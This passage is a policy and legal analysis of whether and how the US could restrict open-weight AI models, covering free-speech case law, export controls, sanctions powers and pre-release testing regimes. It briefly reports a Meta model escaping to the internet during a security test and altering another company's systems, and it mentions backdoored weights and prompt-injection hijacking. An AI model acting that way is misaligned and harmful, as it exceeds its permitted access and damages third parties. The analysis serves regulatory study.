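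If the model size needed for K3's abilities shrank at the same rate, a model with those abilities would fit on a laptop in about two years. The size may well shrink more slowly, since carrying out a 32-step attack on a network is much harder than answering exam questions. But the size of today's models helps regulators only temporarily, and a rule based on the number of parameters, like one of the tests in China's draft, would not cover the smaller successor.

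### Ordinary businesses and determined attackers

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the government could enforce a ban on open models that failed a safety assessment, because people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and these companies are all subject to American law. MacCarthy expects a ban to push dangerous models underground, where most companies would avoid them. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, disagrees. He thinks a ban would stop only legitimate American users while "bad actors abroad would simply download them".

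MacCarthy and Peng could both be right, because a ban can greatly reduce ordinary use without denying the model to attackers. Suppose 10,000 companies and 20 criminal groups use a model, and a ban persuades 99% of the companies and a quarter of the groups to stop. Only 100 companies still use the model, but 15 criminal groups still use it to attack people. Some of the companies that stopped may have been using the model for defence, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

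If the government's main aim is to make American companies less dependent on Chinese models, it may not need a ban. A person familiar with the administration's discussions told Axios that procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure were already reducing that dependence, though more slowly than a ban would. Companies respond to such pressure because they have lawyers, auditors and customers to worry about. Cursor's promise to explore phasing out Chinese models after only a congressional inquiry fits this account.

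Attackers also differ in how determined they are. A foreign intelligence service will keep a copy of any model it wants. Many criminals prefer whatever is cheap and convenient, and some ARTEX users probably rented access to DeepSeek's models instead of running their own copies. Restrictions on rental could hinder such criminals, at least until capable models can run on a laptop.

MacCarthy compares a ban on dangerous models to laws against guns and child sexual abuse images, which reduce harm even though some people break them. Abuse images are the closer comparison because they are also files, but nearly every country prohibits them and the big internet companies search for them. There is no similar consensus on AI models. MacCarthy recognises that people and facilities outside American jurisdiction are the real problem, and wants the United States to seek China's cooperation by making access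 to the American market depend on safety tests.

Restrictions could also make the use of open-weight models harder to see. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited. The survey concerned public AI services and employers' rules, so it offers little evidence of how people would respond to a criminal law, but it suggests that ordinary companies would not comply perfectly either. Gomes would rather build controls into chips so that the hardware could report or limit what it runs, though these controls wouldn't cover the chips people already own.

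### Encryption exports in the 1990s

People who think restrictions on weights are futile often argue that governments can't control information. The United States has tried to do so several times, with mixed results.

Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to export it. In practice they could sell mass-market software abroad fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. A 128-bit key, which Americans could use at home, has about 3.4×10^38. So Netscape offered a strong version of its web browser in the United States and a weak one for export. In August 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted with the weak version in eight days, using spare computing time on about 120 workstations and a few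 larger machines.

Strong encryption still spread abroad. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The federal government investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, because the rules didn't treat books like software. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

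The government removed most of the restrictions in January 2000, under pressure from industry and after courts had begun to treat source code as speech. But for most of the 1990s, the controls had kept strong encryption out of the products that ordinary people abroad used. A determined user could get PGP, but most people used whatever came with their software, so intelligence agencies could read far more traffic than if every browser had included strong encryption.

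The controls also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade encryption, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it. Restrictions on open weights could similarly leave law-abiding users with weaker tools for defence.

Weights are as easy to copy as encryption software but much harder to recreate. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description of the mathematics, so foreign companies didn't need American code. A developer with a full description of a frontier model's design would still need scarce chips and a great deal of money to recreate it. Restricting weights before publication is therefore more promising than restricting encryption was, provided no other developer publishes a comparable model. This advantage ends once the weights are published, because people can then copy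 them instead of recreating them.

### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for The Progressive, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no access to secret documents and pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government went to court under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it. In March a federal judge ordered the magazine not to publish.

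The secret was already getting out. In May a researcher working with the defence found a government report with similar information on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, described much the same ideas in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The Madison Press Connection printed the letter on 16 September. The government abandoned its case the next day, and The Progressive published Morland's article in its November issue.

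The court order delayed the article by about six months and greatly increased its publicity. Yet no country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article. A builder would also need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, a working fission bomb to set off the reaction, and a large staff of specialists. Governments could still control these after the idea became public.

Published weights are more dangerous than the article in one respect, because they are the working product, not just an explanation of it. Someone who downloads K3 doesn't have to solve any of the problems Moonshot solved. Accelerators are a physical requirement, somewhat as uranium is for a bomb, but companies rent them by the hour to customers worldwide. The comparison with a bomb works better for biological weapons, because someone with a model's advice still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill.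 Governments can regulate suppliers of those materials whether or not the model is public.

### Files for 3D-printed guns

In May 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a plastic single-shot pistol. Anyone with a 3D printer could print the parts and use a nail as the firing pin. Within days the State Department told the group to take the files down, because posting them might count as exporting arms without a licence. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times and copied them to file-sharing sites.

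The government settled with the group in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued and a federal judge blocked the agreement. In 2020 the Trump administration moved most such files to the Commerce Department's export rules. Under those rules, which took full effect for the files in 2021, people generally need a licence to post online a file that a machine can use directly to make a gun. American export rules usually don't cover freely published software, as Stout describes, so this licence requirement is an exception. It could be a model for a rule on weights, if the courts allowed one.

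The restrictions did not remove the Liberator from the internet, and hobbyists have since designed much better guns. In 2020 one group released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon that people can build without buying regulated gun parts, and rebels in Myanmar have used it in combat. The restrictions did keep the files off many mainstream sites and gave prosecutors grounds for charges. The Australian state of New South Wales, for example, has made it a crime to possess the files without authorisation. Police can also look for the guns, ammunition and parts.

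Printed guns are the closest of the three cases to open weights, because the files spare the person who downloads them most of the work. But a gun file is only a few megabytes and a suitable printer costs a few hundred dollars, so printing a gun is much more like running a 20-billion-parameter model than running K3, which few people have the hardware for. Police can also find a printed gun, whereas someone who uses a model to attack a computer network leaves only traces on the victim's machines and perhaps in a cloud company's records.

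## Would United States law allow a restriction?

A rule on model weights like the one on gun files would need its own legal basis. Federal agencies mostly act under powers Congress has given them, and several of the powers they might use have exceptions for published or informational material. Congress could remove those exceptions, but the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech," would also limit a new statute.

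### Code as speech

Courts first faced this problem in the dispute over encryption exports. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. The State Department told him he would need a licence for the program, the paper and even a set of instructions in English. He sued, and a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him two to one in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999).

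The majority focused on source code, the version of a program that people write and read. It treated source code as expression because cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government objected that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can control a machine directly. The majority answered that expression doesn't lose its protection because it also has a useful function.

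The judges then found that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed on speech before it occurs. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no time limit applied once they referred a case to the president, and the applicant could not appeal to a court. Under an older Supreme Court case on film censorship, a licensing system must set a short deadline, provide prompt court review, and require the government to go to court and prove its case.

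*Bernstein* is weaker support for open weights than its reputation suggests. The judges wrote, "We do not hold that all software is expressive." The full court later agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, then sent the case back to the trial court after the government loosened its rules, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Other courts still cite the opinion's reasoning but aren't bound by it.

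The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still binding precedent in its region. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department required a licence for this, but not for code printed in a book, as PGP's was. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that a judge should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. It added that national security can outweigh free speech, and left the lower court to decide whether it did in this case.

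In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), film studios had obtained an order requiring a website to take down a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit held that the code was speech but upheld the order because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock the discs, not anything it communicated to readers.

A rule against publishing models that can break into computer networks would resemble the one in *Corley*, while a rule against models that repeat Chinese government propaganda would target a message. A rule against models that explain how to grow a virus is harder to classify. Such a model does harm only if somebody reads and uses the explanation, so a court might decide that the rule targets information.

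The classification matters because it determines what the government has to prove.

| Kind of law | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| Targets a message ("strict scrutiny") | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it |
| Ignores the message but burdens speech ("intermediate scrutiny") | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a law that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary |
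| Requires a licence before speech | Clear criteria, a short deadline and prompt review by a court |
| Regulates something other than speech | Usually just a rational reason |

Evidence on marginal risk would matter in court under intermediate scrutiny. The Sixth Circuit, following the Supreme Court, required the government to show that the harms are real and that its rule would reduce them "in a direct and material way". The government would find this difficult if an American developer wanted to publish a model no more dangerous than one anybody can download from China, but easier if the model were far ahead of every other open one.

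### What the TikTok case adds

In 2024 Congress passed a law that barred companies from helping to "distribute, maintain, or update" TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The app had more than 170 million American users. The Supreme Court upheld the law against a First Amendment challenge in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They used intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern that China could collect Americans' data was unrelated to what people said on TikTok. The government could rely on a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, without proving that China had already used the app in this way, and the justices gave considerable weight to its judgement on national security. Congress also didn't have to deal with every other app that collects data.

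This would help a government that wanted to restrict Chinese models. The court also repeated that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot could not use them to defend its decision to publish in China. Americans who want to read or use what it publishes do have First Amendment rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it.

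The data argument doesn't apply well to K3, because Moonshot neither receives data from downloaded copies nor controls them. The government would need another reason unrelated to any message, and the obvious one is security flaws. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek's R1 became up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when a prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

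Just Security also objects that Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions on history and territory, even when they run on American hardware. Using this objection to justify a restriction could weaken the legal case for it. The government made a similar argument about TikTok, that China might secretly manipulate what users saw, and the Supreme Court avoided ruling on it because the data argument was sufficient. A law whose main purpose was to keep Chinese views out of American software would probably face strict scrutiny.

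The justices stressed that their ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at anyone else would need its own analysis.

### Are weights speech?

Supporters of First Amendment protection for weights can start from the cases on code. Researchers publish weights so that others can study, test and change a model, which a description in words would not let them do as well. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* quotes *Corley*'s explanation that code qualifies as speech because it often conveys information a person can understand and assess.

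Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, looks at the values a developer puts into a model. Anthropic's staff write a "constitution" of principles and train Claude to follow it. Özden compares this with a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court treated custom wedding websites as "pure speech", even though they were a commercial product. The comparison fits a developer that shapes a model's character better than it fits one that just publishes a capable coding tool.

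A restriction on weights may violate the First Amendment even if weights are not speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink because it burdened newspapers, even though paper and ink are not themselves speech. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that a model's outputs are information that the public has a right to receive. If so, a ban on the weights that produce them would burden that right.

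The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024) makes the best case against protection in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. A programmer can read a page of source code and understand it, but even an expert can't read billions of weights. People use weights almost entirely to make a computer do something. Weights are similar in this way to object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs, which the *Bernstein* appeal judges left out of their ruling.

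Rozenshtein also answers the argument that weights are speech because they are the best way to explain a model, using an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. Otherwise every object would be speech about itself, and the First Amendment would apply to everything.

Other scholars deny that model outputs are speech. Salib argues that nobody communicates anything when a model produces text. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) that models have no intentions, so their outputs aren't speech and users have no free-speech right to receive them.

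Rozenshtein accepts that people may have a right to use AI models, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because its object code isn't speech. But he argues that most users rely on closed models or cloud services and don't need the weights. That is true, but a law firm that must keep its files on site or a researcher who wants to alter a model can't simply switch to a closed service.

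Rozenshtein has the better argument about the files themselves, because hardly anyone learns anything by reading weights. But a broad ban would still burden people who use open models to write, research and obtain information. A court would most likely do what the Supreme Court did with TikTok, and assume that the First Amendment applies before asking whether the restriction passes intermediate scrutiny.

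No court has decided whether publishing weights is protected speech. The closest recent ruling, by a federal trial judge in Florida in 2025, concerned a chatbot's output. In a lawsuit over a teenager's death, the judge was not prepared at that early stage to treat the chatbot's words as speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the judge's reasoning was contrary to law and logic. The case settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

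The same arguments came up over SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024. Critics said it would censor both weights and outputs. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* was written by people who disagreed about whether the bill was a good idea but all found the constitutional objection weak.

### Export controls and the Entity List

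The Commerce Department controls exports under a 2018 statute and the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technology as well as goods. Model weights fit these rules fairly well. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself.

The June order against Anthropic had a weaker basis, because it covered people who only used the models through a service. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that such users never see the weights, and that Commerce has said potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if existing law covered it. The lawsuit by one of Anthropic's customers raised these points, but the courts may not have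 to resolve them now that the controls have ended.

The main obstacle to restricting open weights is the exclusion for published material. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software falls outside the export rules once it is "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory, takes this to include anything open to the general public online. A model posted on Hugging Face for anyone to download and pass on would normally qualify, but one sent only to approved researchers would not.

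The exclusion has exceptions for some encryption software and for the gun files. Commerce could try to add one for the weights of very capable models. Publishing such a model would then require a licence, and the developer could challenge the rule as a prior restraint. The 2018 statute strengthens this challenge because it exempts export decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, although courts can still hear constitutional claims. A licensing rule without clear criteria or a deadline would have much the same faults as the one in *Bernstein*.

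Export controls also work in one direction, so they don't affect an American who downloads a Chinese model.

The Entity List does not stop Americans from using a listed company's open models either. It requires a licence to send the company controlled goods, software or technology, which mainly makes it harder for a developer to buy American chips, though a listing may also frighten off customers. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, under its earlier name Zhipu, and Hugging Face could still lawfully use Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios reported that Commerce considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories in 2025, and described this as effectively cutting off American access to their models, but Z.ai's listing did not have that effect.

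### Emergency powers and supply-chain rules

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, block transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest. Most American sanctions are based on this law. If the Treasury imposed full blocking sanctions on Moonshot, American companies generally could not pay it or sign contracts with it.

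The Berman Amendment of 1988, which Congress later broadened, bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". The exemption applies regardless of format, and the statute's examples include films, artworks and CD-ROMs.

The exemption helped defeat President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, in 2020. Two federal courts found that the ban exceeded his powers under IEEPA and blocked it before it took effect. The government argued that it was regulating business services, not videos. The judges replied that the ban would still stop Americans from exchanging videos with people abroad, and so would indirectly regulate informational materials.

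Whether the exemption covers weights is less clear. A model running in Ohio produces its text there, whereas TikTok videos cross borders, so a challenger would have to show that the weights themselves are informational materials. The exemption's broad wording about formats favours the challenger, but the government could reuse Rozenshtein's argument that weights are mainly instructions for a machine.

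In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs (Open Legal Blog Archive). That ruling doesn't necessarily rule out a ban on models. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for the President to Impose Tariffs* (2025) explains that the statute never mentions tariffs but does give the president power to "regulate" or "prohibit" imports.

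Of the existing powers, the technology supply-chain rules are best suited to restricting Chinese models. They come from a 2019 executive order, signed by Trump, that lets the Commerce Department prohibit the "acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of information technology from companies subject to a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction, if the technology poses an undue or unacceptable risk.

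Commerce has used the rules in two ways. In June 2024 it banned one company's products, the antivirus software made by Russia's Kaspersky. It did so regardless of the software's quality, because antivirus software has deep access to a computer and Russian law could force Kaspersky to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 Commerce banned a category, certain connected-car technology from any company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Just Security suggests that either approach could stop American companies from hosting Chinese models. Axios reports that Commerce drafted such rules in 2025, but opponents inside the administration blocked them.

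Kaspersky could have made a safe product dangerous by sending an update, but Z.ai can't update a model that someone has already downloaded. Commerce would therefore have to show that the weights themselves are dangerous, for example because they contain a hidden backdoor, or limit its rule to services that stay connected to China. The 2019 order also relies on IEEPA, so a ban on the files would face the same objection about informational materials.

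### Procurement and a new Act of Congress

The government has much more freedom as a customer. It can refuse to buy Chinese models and can require its contractors to avoid them in federal work, as it has done with other technology. July's order against DeepSeek is a restriction of this kind. Kaspersky challenged an earlier law that removed its software from federal computers, claiming Congress had punished it without a trial. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2018 because protecting government systems was a legitimate purpose. But procurement rules don't apply to a company that does no work for the government.

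A new Act of Congress could override the published-material exclusion and the Berman Amendment, leaving only the constitutional limits. The TikTok law is a useful model because it penalizes companies that distribute or host the app, not the people who use it. Senator Hawley's bill, read literally, would have covered users as well.

A statute would have the best chance in court if Congress based it on evidence of specific dangerous abilities, said which models it covered, and gave developers a quick decision and a right of appeal. After the order against Anthropic, Rozenshtein called for a framework with "meaningful standards and a defined process," both of which the order lacked.

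### A Chinese model on an American company's machines

Suppose a manufacturer in Ohio downloads GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face and runs it on its own servers. A cloud provider is involved only if the manufacturer rents machines or access to the model instead. The table shows how far each power extends.

| Power | Z.ai, the developer | Hugging Face, the host | Cloud provider | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
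| Export controls | Limit its access to American chips | No effect on a published file | No effect on running the model for Americans | No effect on the download |
| Entity List | Already listed | May offer the file | May run the model, but may not send Z.ai controlled technology | May use the model |
| Emergency powers | Could block its property and payments | Ban on the file open to challenge as informational material | Could bar contracts with Z.ai | Ban on the download open to the same challenge |
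| Supply-chain rules | Could cost it American business | Could bar hosting, with the same challenge likely | Could bar hosting; stronger case if the service connects to China | Could bar use on paper |
| Procurement | Could lose federal sales | Affects only federal business | Affects only federal business | Affects only federal work |
| New Act of Congress | Hard to enforce in China | Could bar hosting | Could bar hosting | Could bar use, but hardest to justify and enforce |

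No power in use in December 2026 makes the manufacturer's conduct illegal. The supply-chain rules come closest, since the 2019 order mentions "use". But when Commerce applied them to Kaspersky's software, it banned new sales and then updates, and let the product become obsolete. It did not penalise people who kept running the software. An old copy of GLM-5.3 would also fall behind newer models, but it would keep working.

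The Atlantic Council asks what would happen if an American start-up improved a Chinese model, or if someone in Europe hosted the new version. A rule covering anything a Chinese company "designed" or "developed" might extend to American products built on Chinese models, such as Cursor's Composer 2. A rule limited to files supplied by Chinese companies would be easy to avoid, because an American could change the weights slightly and republish them.

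### An American developer that wants to publish

If Meta wanted to publish a new model, the government could easily find the company, its staff and its servers, but several of the powers would no longer apply. The Entity List and the supply-chain rules could not target Meta because it is not a foreign company, and the Berman Amendment protects exports of informational materials as well as imports. The government could refuse to buy Meta's products, but a company of that size might publish anyway.

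Export controls would be the most plausible existing power. Commerce could send Meta an "is-informed" letter before the release, as it did to Anthropic, and require a licence to transfer the weights to foreigners. Meta could reply that the export rules don't cover weights published for everyone. The letter would be easier to defend if Commerce had first written an exception to that exclusion, like the one for gun files.

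Meta would also have a stronger First Amendment case than Moonshot, because it is an American company speaking from the United States and the government would be blocking the release in advance. Judges have occasionally accepted such a restraint on security grounds, as in The Progressive's case, but that case ended before an appeals court could rule. The government would have its best chance with a model whose dangerous abilities it had tested and could demonstrate to a judge, if no comparable weights were available from anyone else.

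## What could a government require short of a ban?

The government would have to test a model before it could show a judge that the model is dangerous. Several proposals begin with a test, though they differ on who would run it and what would happen if a model failed. Others regulate the companies that host models, build products on them or sell access to them, rather than publication itself.

| Proposal | Who is bound | Harm it could prevent | Effect on a foreign developer | Cost to small developers |
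|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers of the most capable models | Publication of a model that makes attacks much easier | None, unless market access depends on passing | Low if exempt, otherwise high |
| Staged release | The developer | Attacks before defenders are ready | None, unless its own government requires stages | Running and monitoring a service first |
| Tiered access | Developers and the people who download | Dangerous models reaching unvetted users | None, unless its own government joins in | Low for weak models, high for specialised risky ones |
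| Duties on hosts | Model-sharing sites, cloud companies, coding platforms | Businesses using insecure models, easy rental by criminals | Could lose hosts in that country | Hosts may drop obscure models |
| Liability by control | Everyone, for their own decisions | Careless release and careless products | Hard to sue | Legal risk and insurance |
| API policing | Companies that sell access | Large-scale copying, misuse of hosted models | Loses access to models it copies | Low, unless rules also hit lawful distillation |

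### Testing before release

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and calls for rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's. A qualified outside body would test models above a computing threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If a model failed, the government could have its release "blocked or reversed", though a release of open weights could not be reversed.

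Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published the same month, gave more detail. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and that each year either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. An independent evaluator would examine the developer's best models and its unredacted risk report, then publish a review. An agency could fine the developer, block its new releases until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, Congress could require the agency to go to court first or let it act only on a short list of violations.

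The framework has no separate rule for open weights, which seems to leave a gap. The evaluator reviews a report that the developer must update every six months, so a developer could publish a new model's weights between reviews. If the next review found the model dangerous, it would be too late to recall the weights. In his July post on Anthropic's website replying to the open letter, Amodei asks for tests before release, which would close the gap.

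The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, relies mainly on disclosure and audits. According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, it would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level no released Chinese model had reached by October. Its main duties apply to developers that, over three years, have both earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A laboratory that gave all its models away could spend billions of its investors' money and still escape these duties because it had little revenue.

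MacCarthy argues that a plan to publish weights shouldn't exempt a developer from testing. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting that version from the tests the closed one needed.

David Sacks calls the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects long waits for model approval, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that he and other critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

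Exempting small developers answers much of the complaint about regulatory capture. Whether testing creates queues depends on staff and deadlines. A former State Department official, writing about testing standards in Just Security, saw CAISI test DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release. The results then sat in the Commerce Department for months because its leaders were indecisive. The former official estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing programme.

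A country's testing rule binds foreign developers only if they want something from that country, such as access to its market. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes allowing models onto the American market only if they pass tests, and withdrawing them if later tests reveal a flaw. China would have little basis to object on principle, because it already requires foreign and domestic developers to submit models to its internet regulator before offering them to the public. But those checks focus more on the content a model produces than on whether it could help someone carry out an attack.

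Any test of an open-weight model has to allow for what people will do to the model after its release. Toh and Jain argue that testers learn little about modified versions by evaluating the original. MacCarthy responds to such objections that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. But as Toh and Jain point out, the provider of a closed model can detect this and cut off access. A better answer is to remove the model's refusals before testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Testers still can't anticipate every modification, and a model may become more capable when someone connects it to better tools.

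### Stages and tiers

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the American company tested its Inkling models before publishing them. Staff ran their own tests, brought in four outside organisations, and trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. The company concluded that publishing the models was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

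Thinking Machines expects the balance of risks to change as its models approach the frontier, so it suggests releasing stronger ones in stages. A few defenders might first use a model through an API to find and fix weaknesses, as Anthropic arranged with Mythos Preview. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the company's servers, while vetted safety researchers examined its internals. Next, the public would get monitored access, so the company could see how people try to misuse the model while it can still withdraw it. The company would publish the weights only if the evidence supported it, and a model could stay at an earlier stage until society's defences improved.

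Thinking Machines, which sells hosted fine-tuning, says that such a service captures most of the benefits of openness. A hospital that must keep its data on site would probably disagree. The company also doesn't specify what evidence should move a model to the next stage or how to measure whether society is ready. A law would have to settle both, or an agency could hold a model at one stage forever. The FRONTIER Act contains a modest version of this staged approach, listing the release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which would require a new disclosure.

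Staged release costs a small developer money because it has to run a service before it can upload the files. At the assumed $3 per chip per hour, the 16 chips needed to run one copy of a model like K3 would cost about $210,000 over six months, before any spending on monitoring. Staged release also delays public access to a given level of capability for only a limited time. In AISI's hacking tests, the best open-weight model matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. If an American developer took a year to complete its stages, a foreign one might publish an equally capable model first.

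Under tiered access, access to a model depends on how dangerous it is. Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open but let only verified researchers download those that cross a danger threshold and have clear scientific value. UK Biobank, a large medical database, already vets researchers this way. Other people could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. The checks would have to be much stricter than those that failed to stop Meta's first Llama from leaking. Özcan and colleagues concede that some models may eventually be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

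Toh and Jain propose a tier for learning, in which open weights are appropriate, a tier for research and business, in which access tightens as capability rises, and a frontier tier with no public downloads. An independent body would rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability (C), autonomy (A), the stakes of its field (D), and its intended use and safety record (S). The system's tier is its highest rating:

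T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A protein-design program might be rated 2, 1, 3 and 2. It would go into the frontier tier because of its field, despite its modest general abilities. The rule is cautious, but it could put a small laboratory with one specialised model under the same restrictions as OpenAI.

### Lessig's case for treating weights differently

Vetting people before they can download something goes against the habits of open-source programmers. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons, which provides licences for sharing work freely, thinks it is justified for model weights. In a 2024 essay in The Economist, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar*, he argues that whatever weights can teach "must be weighed against the enormous risk of misuse" once models are highly capable. According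 to the blogger Pedro's 2024 summary, *Should AI models be freely available by Lawrence Lessig*, he would freely share a model's source code, training data and the code for running it, and put significant restrictions only on the weights.

Most open-weight developers do the opposite of Lessig's arrangement, under which anyone could learn how to build a model but would need chips and money to make one. The expense would stop most criminals, but also most of the researchers and small companies that now build on free weights.

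Lessig rejects the argument that openness will make AI safer as it did ordinary software. "You basically have a bomb that you're making available for free," he said in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, adding that nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country the bomb. The comparison is too strong for most models, and Lessig thought those available at the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk. He also said that open models were the only way for developing countries to get AI. He said he might worry less if chips could shut down dangerous models and people couldn't remove the safeguards.

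### Hosts, product builders and API providers

Just Security's article on testing standards would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, write standards for the models offered by cloud companies, coding platforms and sellers of business software. The standards would cover, among other things, how easily an attacker can hijack a model with instructions hidden in text it processes. NIST can't make its standards binding, but customers and federal agencies can require them in contracts. For example, defence contracts now require contractors to follow NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information.

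Hosts currently promise little about the models they offer. Microsoft, for example, says in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly, which include Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves customers to assess the risks. Requiring hosts to test models would protect a company that rents one with a security flaw.

The effect on small developers depends on what a government requires hosting platforms to check. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. If it had to test them all, it would probably delete the obscure ones. Checking where a file came from and whether anyone has tampered with it would be much cheaper.

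In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) would give model-sharing sites roughly that lighter duty. Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, wants each party to answer for the decisions it controls. Developers would answer for training, testing and release, and users for deliberate misuse. Companies that build products would answer for what a model can access and which actions need human approval. For example, if a company lets a model delete customer records without approval, the company, not the model's developer, could have prevented the loss by changing a permission.

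Buytaert compares this with road safety. Manufacturers certify their cars, drivers need licences, and in many American states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

Liability works less well for catastrophes. If a start-up worth $50 million published a model that helped cause $1 billion in damage, the victims could recover at most about 5% of their losses from the company. They would find it even harder to collect from a developer in China with no American assets, or from an attacker nobody can identify.

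Buytaert would let a government block a release in exceptional cases. The government would need clear evidence that publishing the model would make catastrophic harm much easier to cause than it already is with closed models and other available tools, and that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was dangerous enough to justify blocking its release.

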